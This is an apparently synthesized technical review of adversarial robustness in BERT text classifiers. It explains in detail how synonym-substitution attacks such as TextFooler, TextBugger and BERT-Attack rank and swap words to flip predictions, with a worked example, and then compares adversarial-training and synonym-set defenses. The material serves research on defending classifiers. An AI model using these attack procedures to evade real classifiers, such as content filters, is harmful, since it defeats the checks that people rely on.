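# Comparing BERT-era text defenses under the same synonym-substitution attacks

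## How synonym-substitution attacks work and how robustness is scored

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. From late 2018, a common way to build one was to fine-tune BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning briefly continues the model's training on labelled examples of the task. Such classifiers do well on ordinary text but are easy to mislead. A synonym-substitution attack searches for near-synonyms that, when swapped into a text, make the classifier's prediction wrong. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published a series of these attacks and many defenses against them, but each group chose its own conditions for testing its defense.

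### What the attacker has to work with

BERT splits a text into words and word fragments and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. The base version uses 768 numbers per vector and passes the vectors through twelve layers, which adjust each vector based on its neighbours. A final step produces one raw score per class. The classifier converts these scores into confidences that sum to 1 and predicts the class with the highest confidence.

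Two datasets recur in this literature. AG News contains news items of about 43 words on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and IMDB contains film reviews of about 215 words, labelled positive or negative. Fine-tuned BERT correctly classifies well over 90% of AG News items and slightly over 90% of IMDB reviews.

Pixel values vary continuously, so someone attacking an image classifier can use calculus to find the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's error fastest, then shift the whole image slightly that way. This is harder with text because no word lies halfway between "good" and "decent", and a word vector moved slightly in the direction that raises the error will usually match no word at all. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) adds that people rarely notice a changed pixel but do notice a changed word, and that one word can reverse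 the meaning of a sentence.

The remaining step is to search the possible substitutions. A text of W words with T permitted replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) note in *Searching for a Search Method*. For a 43-word news item with 50 replacements per word, that number has 74 digits, so practical attacks use shortcuts instead of trying every version.

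### A greedy attack, step by step

The usual shortcut is a greedy search, which changes one word at a time and never goes back. TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, became a standard test for later defenses. It begins by ranking the words. The attacker deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and records the drop in confidence:

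I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w)

Here F_y(X) is the classifier's confidence in the correct label y for the text X. If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the formula also adds the rise in confidence for the new label. The attacker then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking.

The attacker then takes the most important word and finds its 50 nearest neighbours in a separate set of word vectors, ranked by cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way). The attacker discards neighbours with a different part of speech, puts each remaining candidate into the text, and compares the new version with the old using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector. Candidates below a similarity threshold are also discarded, and the classifier scores the rest. If any of them flips the label, the attack has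 succeeded, and the attacker picks the flipping candidate with the highest sentence similarity. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the candidate that most lowers confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the words run out before the label flips.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier rates "The service was quick and the food was excellent" positive with confidence 0.94. Deleting "excellent" lowers the confidence to 0.55, deleting "quick" lowers it to 0.80, and deleting any other word lowers it by at most 0.03. The attacker therefore tries to replace "excellent" first, with a substitution that must meet a similarity threshold of 0.84.

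| Replacement tried | Sentence similarity | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| excellent → superb | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| excellent → outstanding | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| excellent → commendable | 0.91 | 0.62 (kept) |
| excellent → extravagant | 0.78 | rejected, never scored |
| quick → fast | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| quick → rapid | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| quick → hasty | 0.89 | 0.44 (flips the label, chosen) |
| quick → hurried | 0.87 | 0.41 (flips the label) |

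The result is "The service was hasty and the food was commendable", which the classifier labels negative. The attacker changed two of the nine words and sent 17 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and seven for the replacements that passed the similarity check. A reader may object that calling service hasty is not a compliment, and critics of these attacks have raised the same objection with data to support it.

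Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, BERT's accuracy on attacked AG News texts rose from 12.5% to 80.8%. Removing the sentence-similarity check strengthened the attack, but by a smaller amount, lowering accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews from 13.6% to 11.2%.

### Where the replacements come from

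The three attacks that matter most for the later comparisons follow this outline and differ mainly in their synonym set, the list of replacements allowed for each word.

TextFooler takes a word's candidate replacements from its nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors. Ordinary word vectors place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, which puts "worst" near "better". Counter-fitting corrects this by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart.

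TextBugger combines one kind of synonym replacement with four kinds of misspelling. For each word, it tries inserting a space inside it, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike or adjacent-key character ("0" for "o"), and replacing the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors. It keeps the edit that lowers the model's confidence most, provided the sentence's similarity to the original stays above 0.8. When the attacker cannot see inside the model, TextBugger ranks sentences before ranking the words in them, which reduces the number of queries needed for long documents. Benchmarks group it with synonym-substitution attacks, although it is only partly one.

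BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a second copy of BERT to find substitute words. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so it can predict which words would fit at any position. The attacker hides each word in turn to rank the words by importance, then takes BERT's top predictions at the important positions as candidates. The original word stays visible during this second step because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would predict "dog" just as readily. The candidates suit their context, which neighbours in a fixed vector space may not, but they can differ in meaning from the original word, so for sentiment tasks the attacker has to filter out antonyms with a dictionary. On AG News, Li and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6% by changing 15.4% of the words, with 213 queries per text. They report that TextFooler reduced it to 12.5% by changing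 22.0% of the words, with 357 queries per text.

All three attacks are usually score-based, meaning the attacker sees the model's class scores but not its parameters. A label-only (also called "decision-based") attacker sees only the final label, which is much less informative. In the invented example, deleting any single word leaves the label at "positive", so without scores all nine words would look equally unimportant, and "commendable" would look no more useful than "superb". A defense that hides or flattens its scores, as majority voting tends to do, can therefore do well against these attacks even if the underlying classifier is not much more robust.

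### Four measures

In another invented example, the classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The attacker skips the ten misclassified texts, since they are already wrong, and attacks the other 90, succeeding on 63.

- Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts still classified correctly afterwards: 27 of 100, or 27%.
- Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attacker changed a correct prediction to a wrong one: 63 of 90, or 70%.
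- Query count is the average number of times the attacker consulted the classifier per attempted text. If successes took 200 queries on average and failures 500, it is (63 × 200 + 27 × 500) / 90 = 290.

The first three quantities are related, since accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the TextDefender benchmark, reports that undefended BERT on AG News has a clean accuracy of 94.5% and that TextFooler's attack success rate against it is 79.6%. These figures give an accuracy under attack of 19.3%, close to the reported 19.1%. The small gap arises because the paper measures clean accuracy on the full test set but runs the attack on 1,000 texts drawn from it.

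Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank defenses in opposite orders. Suppose a second classifier labels only 70 of the 100 texts correctly and the attacker fools it on 45 of those. Its attack success rate is 64%, better than the first classifier's 70%, but its accuracy under attack is 25%, which is worse. A defense that lowers clean accuracy looks better by success rate than it should, so accuracy under attack, read alongside clean accuracy, is the safer measure. Query count measures the attacker's effort, and a defense can score well on it even when the attack succeeds on most texts.

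### Why results from separate papers do not rank

All of these numbers depend on the attack's limits as well as the defense. A larger synonym set, or permission to change more words, adds to the altered texts an attacker may try, and a larger query allowance lets the attacker try more of them. Loosening any of these limits makes the same classifier look weaker.

The source of replacement words and the filters applied to them strongly affect how often an attack succeeds. Yoo and colleagues varied only these two things while running the same greedy search against one BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. The attack succeeded on 33.7% of texts with counter-fitted vectors, 54.3% with the lexical database WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, another lexical database. More queries also raised the success rate. With the counter-fitted vectors, a search that tracks a population of candidate texts reached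 47.2%, using about 20,000 queries per text where the greedy search used 189. In the TextDefender benchmark, Li and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell as they enlarged the synonym set, levelling off at about 50 words. They set limits on all of these quantities before comparing defenses.

Similarity thresholds matter at least as much. Like BERT-Attack, the BAE attack takes about 50 candidates per word from BERT's predictions, but it requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, compared with 0.2 for BERT-Attack. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports success rates on AG News of 14% for BAE and 79% for BERT-Attack.

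Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. Undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler is 12.5% in Jin and colleagues' results and 19.1% in the TextDefender benchmark. Hauser and colleagues noticed that TextFooler compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so a text can change a lot through small permitted steps. When they kept the thresholds but compared each version with the original, the attack's success rate dropped from 85% to 25%, which means an accuracy under attack of roughly 71%. A defense that scored 60% would therefore be well above the 12.5% baseline but below the 71% one.

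Comparisons between attacks had the same problem. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reran the two searches with identical constraints in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and found that the genetic search was more successful. TextFooler's advantage had come from looser rules on what counted as a synonym.

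Victim models varied too. TextFooler cut accuracy on IMDB to 0.3% for an LSTM, an older recurrent network, but only to 13.6% for BERT, so a defense's gain over one baseline doesn't reliably predict its gain over the other. Most defense papers also tested against very few attacks, as Li and colleagues complain in the TextDefender paper, so it is unclear whether their methods resist substitution in general or only one particular search method.

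### Do the substitutions preserve meaning?

Counting an attack as a success assumes that the correct label has not changed. Researchers disagree about whether the altered texts keep the original meaning.

Jin and colleagues had human judges assess 100 altered film reviews. The judges gave the altered and original versions the same label 92% of the time and rated their similarity at an average of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues thought the similarity question was too easy, since two long sentences that differ in a few words look similar whatever the words are. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the 4 ("agree") they required. After they tightened TextFooler's thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

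Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers single substitutions in a short stretch of context and asked whether they preserved meaning. TextFooler did best of the four attacks, but only 24% of its substitutions scored above "somewhat agree". An attack usually changes several words, and they counted it as valid only if every substitution was valid. At 24% each, two substitutions are both valid about 6% of the time. Averaging over the number of words the attacks changed gave their headline estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. The calculation treats substitutions as independent, which they are not, though they argue that this error favors the attacks.

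Chiang and Lee (2022) found further support in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* by checking the candidate lists against WordNet. Among 30 candidates drawn from counter-fitted vectors, on average 0.22 were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, and about one more was a synonym in some other sense. BERT's predictions included even fewer synonyms. WordNet is a strict test because its synonym lists are short. For "recommend" in the sense of praising something, it lists only "commend". Still, 27 of the 30 candidates were neither synonyms nor antonyms nor other forms of the word.

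The critics have the stronger argument on whether these substitutions change a text's meaning. Their argument is weaker on whether the substitutions change its label, which is what a classifier has to get right. A review can lose some of its sense and still be recognisably negative, and Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on labels, though with two judges and one set of short reviews. Accuracy under attack is therefore best read as performance on a hard and partly unnatural set of word replacements. It can still be used to compare defenses that face the same set, but 19% accuracy does not mean that true synonyms would fool BERT on four texts out of five.

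## Defenses that train on shifted word vectors or attacked text, and what their authors reported

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and adjusting it until it answers correctly despite the attack. It began in image classification, and researchers adapted it to text in two ways. Embedding-space adversarial training keeps the words of a training text but shifts their vectors in the direction that raises the loss, a measure of error that grows as the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Discrete adversarial training replaces words in the text, using an attack such as TextFooler, and trains on the result.

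Discrete training uses the kind of text an attacker will send the model, but it requires a list of replacement words and usually a compute-intensive search for each example. Embedding-space training requires neither, but most of the researchers who first used it on text wanted higher clean accuracy and treated protection against attackers as secondary, if they considered it at all.

### The min-max objective and PGD

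Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the average loss L on the training texts is small. Embedding-space adversarial training makes the loss small at the worst point near each text:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

X is the text as a table of numbers, with one vector per word or word fragment. The shift δ is a table of the same shape, f_θ is the classifier, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the training data. The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation radius ε limits this length for the whole text, so the limit is the same for a 200-word review as for a five-word sentence. DNE and ASCC, which rely on synonym lists, replace the ball of radius ε with the region spanned by each word's synonyms.

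No one can solve the inner maximization exactly for a network like BERT. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard in image classification in 2018. From the current shift δ_s, it computes

δ_{s+1} = Π( δ_s + α · g(δ_s) / ‖g(δ_s)‖ )

where g(δ_s) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Dividing the gradient by its own length makes every step exactly α long, however steep the loss is. The projection Π then leaves the new shift alone if its length is at most ε and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖, which pulls it back to the surface of the ball.

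Suppose a text consists of one word with a two-number vector, and set α = 0.5 and ε = 0.6. The shift starts at (0, 0) and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The first step moves the shift to (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and is inside the ball. If the gradient keeps its direction, the second step reaches (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.0, so the projection scales it back to (0.36, 0.48).

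PGD-K, the plain form of the defense, takes a fixed number of ascent steps t and then updates the model once, on the last shifted point. In the example with t = 2, the model trains only on (0.36, 0.48). Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, used this procedure with 20 steps, each of length ε/5, and tried radii from 0.1 to 0.4.

PGD-K is slow to train. Each ascent step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, and the update needs one more, so training with t steps takes t + 1 times as many passes as ordinary training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) reports that one round through the 25,000 IMDB training reviews took about two hours on a single graphics card. Yang, Liu and He also compared the shifts produced by one step and by several steps on 1,000 IMDB reviews, and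 found that over 90% of the entries had the same sign. Extra steps therefore seem to change the direction of the shift little, though they can still change its size.

### FreeLB and its original settings

FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", makes use of the points that PGD-K passes through. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the shift can also give the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD-K discards that second gradient at every ascent step. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, keep it and average it over the steps. For each batch of texts, the algorithm runs as follows:

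1. Draw a random starting shift δ_0. Each entry comes uniformly from the range −ε to ε, divided by the square root of the number of entries.
2. Run the classifier on X + δ_s, and compute the gradient of the loss for the parameters and for the shift.
3. Add 1/t of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the shift by α along its own normalized gradient and project it back into the ball of radius ε.
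5. After t rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once with the running total.

The result approximates training on a batch t times as large, in which each text appears at t different distances from its original position:

min_θ E [ (1/t) Σ_{s=0}^{t−1} max_{δ_s ∈ I_s} L(f_θ(X + δ_s), y) ]

I_s is the set of shifts within ε of the original text and within αs of the random starting point. Because the sum runs from 0 to t − 1, FreeLB never trains on the shift that its last ascent step produces. With the same ε, α and t, it therefore trains on shifts closer to the original text than PGD-K does. In the two-number example, starting again from zero, FreeLB would average over (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.4), while PGD-K would use (0.36, 0.48) alone.

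Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random parts of the network on each pass, so each ascent step would search for the weak point of a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same parts switched off for all t steps. On a small inference task called RTE, this raised the median score from 87.1 to 88.1, compared with 85.6 for ordinary training, though scores varied by more than a point between runs.

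They tuned the method on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, using RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT with a longer pre-training. The settings they found best were these:

| Task | What the model decides | ε | α | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 0.15 | 0.1 | 2 |
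| QQP | whether two questions ask the same thing | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another (small dataset) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3 |
| SST-2 | whether a film-review sentence is positive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.4 | 0.04 | 3 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.2 | 0.025 | 3 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
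| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 |

These values matter because the later argument over FreeLB++, a variant without the radius limit, depends on how small the original shifts were. In the TextDefender paper, Li and colleagues cite FreeLB to support their statement that ε is usually very small, such as 0.01. Only WNLI has that value in FreeLB's published settings. The other eight radii are 15 to 60 times larger, and SST-2, the task most like those in the robustness literature, has the largest.

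On SST-2, the small number of steps restricted FreeLB at least as much as the radius ε did. A random starting shift drawn by FreeLB's rule is nearly always about 0.58 ε long, because its length averages over thousands of entries. With SST-2's ε of 0.6, that is roughly 0.35. One step of 0.1 takes the shift to 0.45 at most, and the model trains on nothing further out, so the shift hardly ever reaches the boundary at 0.6. With two steps, half of the training signal also comes from the random starting point, which no search has made harder.

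### A method for generalization

Zhu and colleagues wrote that they were setting aside the security benefits of adversarial training to study its effect on generalization, meaning accuracy on unaltered texts that the model has not seen. Their method raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. By contrast, adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by as much as 10 to 15 points in the studies they cite.

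Zhu and colleagues measured robustness to shifts in word vectors, which PGD training and FreeLB both train on, but ran no attack that changes words. For texts that every model under comparison classified correctly, they ran 2,000 PGD steps to find the largest rise in loss within a small radius. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.0006 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0128 after PGD training and 0.0001 after FreeLB. FreeLB also had the smallest rise on RTE and MRPC.

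Zhu and colleagues argued that an attacker who can move word vectors freely is strictly stronger than one who must pick real words. That is true only if ε, the limit on how far the vectors can move, is large enough to reach the vectors of the replacement words. FreeLB doesn't ensure that ε covers the distance between, for example, "excellent" and "commendable". Zhu and colleagues chose ε by its effect on GLUE scores.

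Ebrahimi and colleagues used grammar tests to study why training on small shifts in word vectors can help on clean text. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News with and without 20-step PGD, then tested whether each model favored a grammatical word over an ungrammatical one in test sentences. On agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to, the original BERT was correct 95% of the time, the ordinarily fine-tuned model 65%, and the adversarially trained model 91%. They concluded that ordinary fine-tuning lets a few words dominate the representation of a sentence, and that adversarial training moderates this. Relying less on a few words may also make a classifier harder to fool with a greedy attack, which changes the most influential words first, but the experiment did not test this. Adversarial training did not always improve accuracy, which fell slightly on AG News validation texts, from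 94.3% to 93.7%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues describe embedding-space training in language processing as mostly a regularization technique, a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. This is why most of the work used only one or a few ascent steps. Yang and colleagues still gave the same account of the earlier methods in 2024.

### TA-VAT and InfoBERT

PGD and FreeLB treat the whole text as one block, while TA-VAT (token-aware virtual adversarial training), which Li and Qiu introduced in 2020, limits the shift of each token (a word or word fragment) separately. It also stores a shift for each token in the vocabulary, built up during training, and starts from that instead of from pure noise. A token that proved vulnerable in one text therefore starts with a more harmful shift in the next. Yang and colleagues count TA-VAT among the methods aimed at generalization, and they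 cite Li and Qiu's experiments as evidence that this type of embedding-space training does little for robustness.

InfoBERT had robustness as its stated goal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, add two terms to the training objective, both based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their full objective is to maximize

I(Y; T) − nβ Σ_i I(X_i; T_i) + κ Σ_k I(T_k; Z)

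X_i is the i-th of the n words, T_i is its vector after BERT's embedding layer, Y is the label, and Z is the vector that BERT's last layer produces for the whole sentence. The weights β and κ set the strength of the added terms. I(Y; T) stands for ordinary accuracy, since the model can predict the label correctly when the vectors contain information about it.

The β term is the Information Bottleneck regularizer, which penalizes word vectors that carry more detail about the exact word than the task needs. If "film" and "movie" lead to the same label, the model doesn't need to distinguish them, and an attacker may be able to exploit the difference. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much an attack can reduce performance. The bound shrinks as the mutual information between words and vectors shrinks, but it includes a constant that remains even when the mutual information is zero.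 The theorem therefore supports reducing mutual information but doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction will withstand an attack, so InfoBERT is not a certified defense.

The κ term, the Anchored Feature regularizer, ties the sentence vector to the words that Wang and colleagues consider reliable. To find them, the algorithm ranks words by the size of the loss gradient for each word's vector. It excludes the highest-ranked words, which an attacker would target, and the lowest-ranked, such as punctuation and "the", which barely affect the prediction. Training then increases the mutual information between the sentence vector and the remaining words, for example those ranked between 50% and 80% of the way up. The ranking needs only one gradient computation because the algorithm never has to shift the word vectors.

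Wang and colleagues claimed that InfoBERT had the best robust accuracy of the time on several adversarial datasets for question answering and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A central one was Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote over several rounds specifically to fool BERT and RoBERTa. The dataset is hard enough to reduce BERT-large's accuracy to 0%. However, its examples are fixed and target the weaknesses of earlier models, and nobody searched for new ones that would fool InfoBERT. They are also not synonym swaps, so success on them gives little indication of how InfoBERT would do on AG News under TextFooler.

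### Training on texts with replaced words

Adversarial data augmentation is the simplest discrete method. A defender trains a classifier, attacks it on its own training texts, adds the altered texts that it misclassifies to the training set under their original labels, and trains a new classifier on the enlarged set. Papers that introduced attacks often ended with this experiment. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that most of these papers tested the retrained model only against the attack that had supplied the extra texts, and they call the improvement "hardly surprising".

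The number of possible alterations is another difficulty. Even under strict limits, a typical IMDB review has something like 10^64 permitted versions, and the procedure adds one of them. MixADA, which Si, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020), tries to fill in the space between the examples. It borrows mixup, a technique that blends two training examples and their labels:

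x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j  and  ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

MixADA blends pairs of training texts, both originals and attacked texts made with real word substitutions. When it blends a positive review with a negative one at λ = 0.7, the result should receive the label "70% positive, 30% negative". Words cannot be blended, so MixADA mixes the vectors inside the model, and some of the points it trains on match no text.

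Augmentation has another weakness that mixing does not fix. The added texts exploit the old classifier's flaws, but the new classifier has flaws of its own. PGD and FreeLB avoid this problem by searching for a new shift at every update. In 2021, two groups did something similar with real words.

Yoo and Qi called their version A2T, for "attacking to training". They train for one round on clean data, then run a new attack on the current model before each of three further rounds. The training loss is the sum of the loss on clean texts and the loss on attacked texts, weighted equally. They also built a faster attack for this training. It computes the gradient of the loss once and ranks each word by the summed absolute values of the gradient at its vector, whereas TextFooler deletes words one at a time to rank them. It also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with a much smaller similarity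 model. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. In a test on IMDB, altering a fifth of the training set gave a more robust model than altering larger shares.

Their results for BERT, with the ordinary model's attack success rate before the arrow and the A2T-trained model's after it, were:

| Attack used in the test | IMDB | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews | SNLI (inference) |
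|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9 → 12.7 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS (WordNet synonyms) | 87.5 → 70.9 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO (HowNet synonyms) | 43.8 → 16.5 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

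On IMDB, the protection carries over to attacks not used in training, even those that draw synonyms from other sources. The TextFooler figures there correspond to an accuracy under attack of about 32%, up from 14%. Very little of the protection carries over on the short reviews and SNLI. SNLI shows the largest improvement in the first row of Yoo and Qi's results, where the attack success rate falls by 70%, but TextFooler still defeats the SNLI model on 92% of texts, even though it takes its replacements from the same kind of word vectors as A2T.

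They also tested the A2T model on 1,000 altered texts per attack that had fooled the ordinary model. On Yelp, it classified 87% of the TextFooler examples correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T model directly, it succeeded slightly more often than it had against the ordinary model. A model can therefore score well on stored adversarial examples, whether generated by a program or written by people as in Adversarial NLI, and still have no protection against an attack that searches for new ones.

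The choice of replacement words affected clean accuracy too. A2T with counter-fitted vectors raised it on IMDB from 94.0% to 94.5%. A variant that took its replacements from BERT's predictions lowered it to 93.1% on IMDB and from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI. Yoo and Qi's explanation is that BERT's predictions often change the meaning of the text, and the model then learns from a wrong label. The dispute over whether substitutions preserve meaning therefore matters for discrete training as well as testing. Yoo and Qi compared A2T with two ordinary forms of data augmentation, one of them back-translation (translating a text into German and back), but not with any embedding-space defense.

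### Discrete and embedding-space training in one experiment

In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) compared FreeLB with offline augmentation, which attacks a finished model once, and online augmentation, which attacks the current model at every training step and fills half of each batch with the results. They used TextFooler's search and their new search, BFF. Unlike a greedy search, BFF keeps a list of all the versions it has scored and continues from the most promising one, so it can return to an earlier version when a path leads nowhere. Another baseline made random permitted substitutions without a search.

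They tested on SST-2, on IMDB and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. BERT-base was the model for SST-2 and IMDB, and RoBERTa-large for BoolQ. A text counted as safe only if both TextFooler's search and BFF failed on it with 2,000 queries each. The accuracies under attack, in percent, were:

| Training method | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
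| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× |
| FreeLB | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 1.8× |
| 8 random versions per text | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 8× |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 56× |
| BFF, offline | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60× |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 58× |
| BFF, online | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 271× |

Adaptation had the clearest benefit. On IMDB, online training with TextFooler gained 26 points over the ordinary model, while offline training gained 8 in about the same time. Training on eight randomly substituted versions of each review protected the model better than training on one version found by a compute-intensive search, which suggests that covering more of the possible substitutions matters as much as finding the most damaging ones.

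Ivgi and Berant conclude that search-based discrete training dramatically outperforms FreeLB. Their results support this for the online methods on IMDB and BoolQ. But on IMDB, FreeLB beat all of the offline methods, which were the common practice, and used a small fraction of the computation. Ivgi and Berant also write that earlier work on embedding-space training had not improved accuracy under attack, but FreeLB raised it by 21 points in their own experiment.

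Ordinary BERT keeps 41.2% accuracy on IMDB under attack because the attacker faced tighter limits than in Jin and colleagues' tests. Ivgi and Berant found many of TextFooler's substitutions unreadable or misleading, so they allowed fewer synonyms, about 3.6 per replaceable word, and let the attacker change at most a tenth of the text. Graduate students correctly labelled 96% of the BFF-altered IMDB reviews, compared with 98% of the originals.

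They also tested whether training against one search protects against others. Offline training with TextFooler raised IMDB accuracy under TextFooler from 70.2% to 77.5%. Under a genetic search the gain was less than three points, and under random substitutions accuracy fell from 73.1% to 67.7%. Online training with BFF raised accuracy by 14 to 29 points under all four searches, although the online training results on IMDB and BoolQ come from single runs because of the training time.

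All four searches and the discrete training methods used the same table of permitted synonyms, so the models trained with those methods had practised on the words the attacker would use. FreeLB did not use the table. Ivgi and Berant had removed FreeLB's limit on the radius, as FreeLB++ later did, but they ran it with only two ascent steps on SST-2 and four on the other datasets. Online BFF's 16-point lead over FreeLB on IMDB therefore combines the benefit of training on real words with the benefit of having access to the attacker's synonyms, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

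## Defenses built on synonym sets, random input changes or proofs

Several defenses from 2019 to 2021, such as online BFF, start from a table that lists the permitted synonyms for each word. The defender then tries to keep the prediction the same across all of them. Some of these methods are certified, meaning they come with a proof that no substitution within the list can change a given prediction. One certified method, RanMASK, needs no list because it hides random words instead of replacing them.

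### Training between the synonyms

The ball of radius ε used in PGD and FreeLB takes no account of where a word's synonyms lie. DNE and ASCC search the convex hull of a word's synonym vectors instead, which is the smallest convex region that contains all of them. Every point in the hull is a convex combination:

v̂ = Σ_j w_j v(s_j), with w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1

The s_j are the word and its synonyms, v(s_j) is the vector of s_j, and w_j is its weight. Suppose the synonyms of "quick" are "fast" and "rapid", and the invented vectors are quick (2, 1), fast (4, 1) and rapid (3, 4). The hull is the triangle with these vectors as its corners. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (2.8, 1.6), which matches no word, while weights of 0, 0 and 1 give "rapid". An attacker who must use these synonyms can only reach the corners, so a classifier that is correct everywhere in the triangle is correct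 on every permitted replacement.

Dirichlet neighborhood ensemble (DNE) draws the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*). One parameter controls whether a draw lands close to a single word or near the average of all of them. From that random start, the algorithm takes gradient steps that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. These steps change only the weights, not the synonym vectors, so the point cannot leave the hull. The model then trains on all the points along the way.

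At test time, DNE draws 16 random copies of its input and averages their class confidences, giving more weight to the more confident copies. If an attacker has already changed "quick" to "rapid", these copies come from the hull around "rapid", which may overlap little with the hull around "quick". Zhou and colleagues therefore also include synonyms of synonyms during training, at less than half the expected weight. On IMDB, the full method kept 75.4% accuracy under a genetic attack. Leaving out the synonyms of synonyms lowered accuracy the most, by 45.0 points. Leaving out the gradient search lowered it by 34.6 points, and using one copy instead of 16 lowered it by 9.4, so most of the protection came from training rather than averaging.

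DNE raised an LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 0.0% to 77.2% on IMDB and from 9.8% to 89.5% on AG News, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points on each. Zhou and colleagues tested BERT only on SNLI, the inference dataset. DNE reached 61.6% under attack there, compared with 19.9% for ordinary training and 58.2% for a form of adversarial training. Its lead over adversarial training was 3.4 points for BERT on SNLI, compared with 45 points for the LSTM on IMDB.

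ASCC, short for adversarial sparse convex combination, addresses a different weakness of the hull. A search inside it can settle on a blend of many words, and no attacker can send a blend. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, therefore subtract a penalty from the loss that the search maximizes:

max_w L − α · (average over words of H(w)), where H(w) = −Σ_j w_j log w_j

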